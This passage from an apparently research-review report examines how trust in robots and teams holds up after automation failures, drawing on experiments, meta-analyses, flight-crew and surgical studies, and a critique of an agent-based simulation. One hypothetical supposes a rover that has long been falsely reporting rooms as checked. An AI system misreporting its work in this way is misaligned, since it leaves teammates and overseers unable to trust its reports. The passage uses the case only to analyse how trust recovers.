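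The mission had six phases of 12 to 16 minutes. In the third, one vehicle broke down and the other had to repair it. In the sixth, one vehicle lost most of its vision and the other had to lead it out. Both were automation failures. After every phase, the operators rated from 1 to 7 how much they could rely on their own vehicle, each human teammate and the team as a whole.

| Average rating | Phase 2 | Phase 3 (breakdown) | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 (poor vision) |
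|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator: own vehicle | 6.14 | 4.95 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
| First operator: team | 6.55 | 6.50 | 6.45 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Second operator: own vehicle | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.09 | 6.41 | 6.27 |
| Second operator: team | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6.41 | 6.50 | 6.59 |

Trust in the vehicles declined in the third phase and returned to its earlier level by the end of the fifth, without an apology. Team trust did not change significantly during the mission (p = .111).

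In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that broke down belonged to the second operator. Yet the first operator, whose own vehicle usually still worked, lost slightly more trust in it (1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the second operator). The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, but the researchers suggest that the first operators were reacting to the detour their vehicle had to make. Alternatively, a breakdown in one machine may make people doubt others of the same type, which would often be reasonable because identical vehicles may share a design fault.

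Team trust survived here but not in the burning building, and mission success cannot fully explain the difference. The researchers had predicted that team trust would hold as long as the mission succeeded. The Minecraft teams repaired their vehicle and carried on, which may have shown them that the team could cope. But the burning-building teams also coped, and found more victims.

Participants may also have had different ideas of who belonged to the team. The robot navigator had a named role alongside the two people, whereas the Minecraft operators supervised their vehicles and, as the researchers acknowledge, may not have thought of them as teammates. Someone who takes "I can rely on my team" to be about the people has no reason to lower the rating when a vehicle breaks down. Neither experiment measured shared mental models, so they cannot show whether a common understanding of the robot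 helped protect team trust.

### People become less reliable too

Robots often need help from people, who may be slower to give it after a robot has failed. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, tested this with 54 people who each played two rounds of a computer game with a simulated robot. Each pair had to move 25 boxes out of a house before time ran out. Either partner could carry a light box, but a heavy one needed both. The person could move a medium box alone, but only at one-thirtieth of normal walking speed.

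The robot worked properly in both rounds for half of the participants and failed in the second round for the other half. In the failure round, it was set to break eight boxes, deliver four to the wrong place and go for three in the wrong order. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call this automation failure, but in this report's terms it is an autonomy failure.

| Average | Working robot: round 1 → 2 | Failing robot: round 1 → 2 |
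|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.15 → 4.02 | 4.15 → 1.44 |
| Liking for the robot (1 to 5) | 4.10 → 4.27 | 4.42 → 2.27 |
| Person's rating of their own trustworthiness | 48.0 → 59.3 | 45.7 → 30.6 |
| Time to answer the robot's call for help | 12.1 s → 7.5 s | 15.0 s → 30.4 s |
| Calls to the robot for help | 6.2 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 4.9 |
| Boxes carried together ÷ boxes carried alone | 1.11 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 0.83 |

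People rated their own trustworthiness by judging statements such as "The robot was able to have complete confidence in my actions." The failing robot had a large effect on trust (p < .001) and small effects on self-rated trustworthiness and response time (both p = .04). The differences in calls for help and joint carrying were not significant. Response times varied widely in the failing group's second round (standard deviation 40 seconds), so a few people who left the robot waiting may account for much of the increase.

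Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that people became less trustworthy towards the robot, but acknowledge that some may just have been playing efficiently. Every box earned ten points, whatever its weight, so a player who ignored a clumsy robot and carried light boxes alone could be less trustworthy towards the robot while doing what was best for the team. Participants were also unwilling to break boxes on purpose, even though the game gave them a reason to, so they had hardly turned against the shared goal.

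The game had only one human player, but slower help could cause more trouble in a larger team. Suppose the rover asks the searcher to open a door, and she ignores the request because the rover failed her earlier. The medic sees the rover standing idle and concludes it has failed again. His trust falls because she didn't respond, and if he tells her the rover is stuck, her trust may fall further.

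A robot could try to break this cycle by keeping track of which people usually answer. Tielman and colleagues use the term "artificial trust" for a machine's own estimate of how far it can rely on someone. A rover with such an estimate could call the medic, who is nearby and free, instead of the searcher. But a robot that said it did not trust the searcher could damage their working relationship. It is also hard for a machine to tell whether someone is unwilling or busy.

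### Trained crews with armed vehicles

In 2020 the US Army measured team trust among soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, as crews in manned vehicles worked with armed unmanned ones in live-fire gunnery and situational training. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the crews often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, but trust among crew members was low to moderate.

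Soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest this may be because the systems were at an early stage of development and completely new to their users. Low trust may therefore have been justified. An analysis of crew members' conversations found that better-performing crews spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing.

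The exercise is valuable because it used real soldiers, vehicles and ammunition. But Brewer and colleagues report no comparison of trust before and after a failure, so it provides no evidence on whether trust stays steady. It does suggest that training on a system is not enough to make a crew trust or use it.

### What an average can hide

Researchers often average members' ratings to get a single figure for a team, but very different teams can have the same average. Here are two invented teams whose members have rated their rover from 0 to 100 after a failure.

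| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 62 | 90 |
| Commander | 60 | 75 |
| Medic | 58 | 15 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Lowest rating | 58 | 15 |

Suppose each person will use the rover if their trust in it is at least 50. Everyone in Team A will use it. In Team B, the searcher sends the rover with supplies to the medic, who refuses to wait for it and walks back to fetch them himself. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would conclude that the failure affected both teams equally.

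Tielman and colleagues explain that organisational psychologists usually define team trust as a belief that the members share. Team B doesn't fit this definition because its members have no shared belief about the rover, and its average of 60 describes an opinion that none of them holds. Researchers should at least report the spread of ratings alongside the average, and say who gave the low ones.

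Averaging trust ratings across relationships can hide just as much. If two people each lose 20 points of trust in the rover and gain 20 points of trust in each other, the average of the four ratings stays the same. Someone reading only the average would think the failure had made no difference, when the two people had started to depend on each other instead of the rover.

*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* instead proposes, as a working hypothesis, that trust in the whole system is limited by its weakest component. By this rule, Team B would score 15 and Team A 58, which predicts their behaviour better than the average does. But the rule can be too strict. The Minecraft operators' trust in their team stayed above 6 when trust in one of its vehicles had fallen below 5. A job that does not involve the medic can also go ahead whatever he thinks of the rover. The paper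 allows for this by requiring enough trust only between the members who must work together on a given task.

Researchers can also measure trust separately at each level of a team. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes a search-and-rescue simulation in which one person works with two groups of autonomous agents. It combines questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures of the person's trust in single agents, in each group and in the full team. Researchers could use such measures to see whether one agent's failure lowers trust only in that agent, in its whole group or in the entire team.

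## Do established teams hold trust better than ad-hoc ones?

The soldiers at Fort Carson had trained with their unmanned vehicles and were still slow to use them, but the exercise had no untrained crews for comparison. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to a familiar robot or a new one, making both robots fail in the same way and tracking trust. Three searches of a large preprint archive found no such experiment, but one may exist in medical databases or in journals whose authors don't post preprints.

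Many experiments with failing robots recruit people who are new to the robot and vary something other than how established the team is. Tabatabaei and colleagues varied whether the robot noticed its mistakes, and *When Robots Say No* varied the wording of a refusal. Milivojevic and colleagues warn that swift trust may be "fragile", but they had no established teams for comparison. The experiment that compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers comes a little closer to testing this, but the friends knew each other and not the drones, and the researchers were studying how opinions of the drones spread.

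### A citation that leads elsewhere

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) nevertheless reports as a settled finding that teams with established collaboration protocols had "more stable trust levels during robot failures than ad-hoc teams". It credits this to "Sanders et al. (2019)".

The matching entry in Kalluri's reference list is *A Model Of Human-Robot Trust* (Sanders, Oleson and colleagues, 2011), which develops a theoretical model of what makes people trust robots. According to the abstract, the model is based on a meta-analysis, and the abstract mentions no comparison between kinds of team. Sanders also published an experiment, *The Relationship Between Trust and Use Choice in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), but in it people rated a robot and then chose between the robot and a human agent for a task. Kalluri may have had another source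 in mind, but unless one turns up, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis with no known experiment to support it.

### What the trust meta-analyses counted

The same research group's *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies. Ten supplied 69 correlations between trust and some other factor. Eleven, including some of the same ones, supplied 47 experimental effects, expressed as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

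Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's performance mattered most for trust, with an average correlation of 0.34 and an average *d* of 0.71. The averages for "environment", which combines the team with the task, were 0.11 and 0.47. There were too few studies to separate the effects of the two.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), a longer version for the US Army, lists every effect. It classifies ten of the 69 correlations and seven of the 47 experimental effects as team collaboration.

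| Team factor | Correlations with trust | Experimental effects (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.16, −0.34, −0.07 | 0.29, 1.70, 0.19 |
| Communication | 0.30, −0.17, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.20, 0.18 |
| In-group membership | 0.07, 0.17, 0.37, 0.46 | None |
| Shared mental models | None | None |

In-group membership roughly means whether people see the robot as one of their own group. None of the 17 effects comes from comparing teams that had a shared history with teams that did not.

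Shared mental models were part of the model, but the meta-analysis produced no effect size for them, and Hancock and colleagues list them among the gaps in the research. The experts they consulted had suggested shared mental models, and the group had used the phrase as a search term. *Antecedents Of Trust In Human-Robot Collaborations* (Oleson, Billings and colleagues, 2011) had already included them in a framework while the meta-analysis was still under way.

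Even the moderate effect of the environment depends heavily on one result, a *d* of 1.70 from an experiment in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more than German participants did. The simple average of the other seven environmental effects is 0.21. The studies also could not show whether trust was stable, because nearly all of them measured it only once, after people had worked with the robot.

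*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock and others, renamed the third category "contextual" and added further factors. Kalluri reports the update's correlation between team factors and trust as 0.27, from eight studies with 483 people, compared with 0.60 for robot performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so team factors account for about 7% of the variation in trust and robot performance for 36%. An average for all team factors cannot show what a shared mental model contributes. The update's references include a well-known experiment on shared mental models, but that experiment tested pairs of people.

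Research on trust in AI has a similar gap. In *Trust in AI*, slides for a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) described human-AI teaming and the effects of context as perhaps the most "under-served" topics.

### Human teams with a shared history

Researchers have studied shared understanding and familiarity much more in human teams, though they have usually measured performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, a term that covers shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. Team cognition correlated with team performance at about 0.38. In the experiment that the 2021 update cites, Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly combat missions on a computer. Pairs with more similar mental models coordinated better, which explained why they also performed better.

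Flight crews provide some of the clearest evidence on familiarity. Foushee and colleagues (1986) put 20 airline crews through a demanding simulated flight. Half had just finished three days of flying, and half had been off duty for at least three days. The tired crews performed better, and further analysis suggested this was because their members had recently flown together. They also talked to one another more.

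Accident records also support this. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 11 of the 15 cases with the necessary records, the accident happened on the crew's first day together. If crews typically stay together for three or four days, only about a quarter to a third of their flights fall on the first day. However, 15 accidents is a small sample, and later days are bound to be somewhat under-represented because an accident on the first day ends the pairing.

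Huckman and Pisano (2006) analysed 38,577 heart operations by 203 surgeons, many of whom worked at more than one hospital. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not significantly with the number they had done elsewhere. A surgeon's skill should carry over between hospitals, so something specific to the hospital seems to matter. This could be familiar colleagues, but also familiar equipment or routines.

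None of these studies measured trust after a teammate failed. A crew that works well together may have fewer failures, which is useful, but that does not mean its trust stays steady when one happens.

### Does a breach by a familiar partner hurt less?

Some experiments on trust between people vary how long a partner behaves well before a breach. Lount and colleagues (2008) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by exploiting the other. The partner broke trust at the start, after five rounds, after ten rounds or never. A breach at the start did lasting damage. Later breaches reduced cooperation only briefly, although some distrust resurfaced near the end of the game. In *Effect of relationship experience on trust recovery following a breach* (2013), Schilke, Reimann and Cook similarly found that more experience with a partner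 before the breach led to better recovery.

These games separate a good record from the other things established teams have, because the players had not trained together, agreed procedures or chosen their partners. The results fit Guo and Yang's model, in which a failure lowers trust less after a long run of successes. But the relationships lasted minutes, and only money was at stake.

In a field study, Robinson (1996) followed 125 newly hired managers for 30 months. When employers broke promises, managers who had trusted them more at the start lost less trust. They were also less likely to think that a promise had been broken. If a search team behaved the same way, its trust in the robot would stay steady partly because people missed the robot's failures, so that trust would be poorly calibrated. However, the managers were all new to their employers, so the study is about high initial trust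 rather than familiarity.

High trust can also make a breach hurt more. Brockner and colleagues (1992) studied commitment to institutions, including that of employees who had kept their jobs through layoffs. Those most committed beforehand reacted most negatively if they thought the institution had acted unfairly. Commitment differs from trust, but a searcher who has relied on a rover for a year might likewise feel more let down than one who first used it that morning.

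Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the failure changes what the team believes about the robot's past work. If a rover's radio breaks today, the rover still did its job yesterday. But the team might instead discover that the rover has long been reporting rooms as checked without entering them. In Guo and Yang's model, an experienced searcher might have Beta(90, 10), for 90 successes and 10 failures, and a newer one Beta(9, 1), so both trust the rover at 0.90. If both learn that two-thirds of those successes were false and recount them as failures, trust falls to 0.30 for each.

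| | Before | After recounting | Successes needed to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer searcher | Beta(9, 1) = 0.90 | Beta(3, 7) = 0.30 | 4 |
| Experienced searcher | Beta(90, 10) = 0.90 | Beta(30, 70) = 0.30 | 40 |

The long record does not reduce the drop in the experienced searcher's trust, and it makes recovery ten times slower. That low trust may be well calibrated, since the searcher has much more evidence of false reports. The numbers are invented, and Guo and Yang's model does not include recounting, but the example shows that a shared history could steady trust after a new fault and keep it low after a deception.

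### A simulation of mixed teams

Kalluri's own contribution is an agent-based simulation, in which simulated individuals follow set rules and the researcher watches how the group behaves. Each scenario simulates five people and five robots over 2,000 steps of about a minute each, or roughly 33 hours of work.

Every simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100. The score rises when a robot succeeds and falls when it fails, and a failure counts for more. Three settings are relevant to established teams:

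- Tenure is the time a person has spent with robots. Kalluri assumes, from earlier research, that experienced people change their trust less after any single outcome.
- Transparency is how well people can see what a robot intends and what its limits are. It alters how strongly the robot's actions and messages affect trust.
- Communication is how often robots send status updates to people nearby. Updates can help restore trust after a failure.

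The simulation assumes that experienced people's trust is steadier, so if its experienced teams kept steadier trust, that would only show that the program had followed its rules. Real teams might behave differently. The simulated people also have no mental model of the robot and no agreed procedure for a failure.

To validate the program, Kalluri compared its correlations with averages from the 2021 meta-analysis. Four of the eight fell inside the published confidence intervals: reliability, transparency, communication and people's general readiness to trust. The order of the effects, from strongest to weakest, was also similar. Tenure was one of the four that fell outside, with a correlation of 0.06 against a benchmark of 0.22. That benchmark is doubtful because it is the meta-analysis's average for human characteristics in general, which Kalluri also used for readiness to trust. Even a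 perfect match would therefore not have confirmed an effect of tenure.

Only one scenario, called "Optimal", starts with experienced people, and it differs from the baseline in several other ways.

| | Baseline | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure at the start (steps) | 0 | 500 |
| Robot reliability | 70% | 82% |
| Robot transparency | 50% | 75% |
| Communication frequency | 40% | 50% |
| Collaboration rate | 40% | 50% |
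| Average trust at the end | 58.6 | 62.6 |

The four extra points of trust could come from any of these changes. The difference in experience is also small. At a minute per step, 500 steps is just over eight hours, and the baseline team gains four times that much experience during the run.

The simulation's least realistic results concern failure. Kalluri set each failure to affect trust 1.5 times as much as a success, but total losses of trust came to only 0.07 to 0.55 times total gains across the five scenarios. Kalluri's explanation is that failures can be too rare to outweigh successes, and that people can regain trust in between. But gains also exceeded losses in a separate test in which robots succeeded only 30% of the time. Successes and failures alone should then have produced a ratio of losses to gains of about

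(0.7 × 1.5) ÷ (0.3 × 1) = 3.5.

The simulation gave 0.53. People must have been gaining trust from something other than the robots' successes, probably including the status updates.

In the scenario with robots that were only 40% reliable, average trust ended at 73.2, up from 70. Kalluri reads this as a warning that people may overtrust bad robots. But in the box-carrying game by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, real people's trust collapsed once the robot began to mishandle boxes. The overtrust may therefore come from the program's rules rather than from human behavior.

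Kalluri acknowledges that averages from a meta-analysis cannot confirm how trust rises and falls over time. The simulation is more useful for generating hypotheses, such as the idea that frequent status updates could keep trust too high when a robot is unreliable.

### Why a difference between teams would not explain itself

Hancock and colleagues retell two stories about military robots. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot "Sgt. Talon", promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts for its work. An armed robot called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007 but was never used in the field, because soldiers did not trust it to work properly in danger. Talon's unit had worked with it for a long time, but the difference in trust may have had other causes. Talon had performed very well, while malfunctions had made SWORD move unexpectedly. The robots also had different jobs, and a mistake by an armed robot could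 kill the soldiers beside it.

Comparisons between established and ad-hoc teams are hard to interpret because teams with more experience also tend to have more training and agreed procedures. An established team may also recover from a failure faster, so the failure does less harm. An organisation deciding what to pay for needs to know which of these factors matters, because writing a procedure might take a day, while building a record of working together might take a year.

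Selection can produce a difference even if history has no effect on anyone. Suppose 100 crews each receive a rover. Whenever it fails, 50 of the crews lose 10 points of trust and the other 50 lose 30, so new crews lose 20 on average. During the first year, 40 of the crews that react strongly give their rover back. The 60 crews that remain lose an average of

(50 × 10 + 10 × 30) ÷ 60 = 13.3 points.

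Established crews now look steadier than new ones, although no crew has changed how it reacts.

Researchers can partly separate these factors with statistics if teams differ enough. Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005) studied 1,151 joint replacements at a teaching hospital, where staff worked in changing combinations, so they could estimate the separate effects of each person's experience, the team's experience working together and the hospital's total experience. Each contributed independently to performance. A similar analysis of robot teams would need records from many crews that swapped members and robots, and repeated trust ratings.

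Random assignment would remove the selection problem, since crews could not choose whether to keep their rover, but it would still leave several effects of time together mixed. Over a month with a rover, a crew would see it succeed and fail, learn where its radio stops working, and probably settle on an informal routine for lost links. If that crew then kept its trust through a failure, the experiment would show that the month together had helped, but not whether an hour's briefing would have helped as much.
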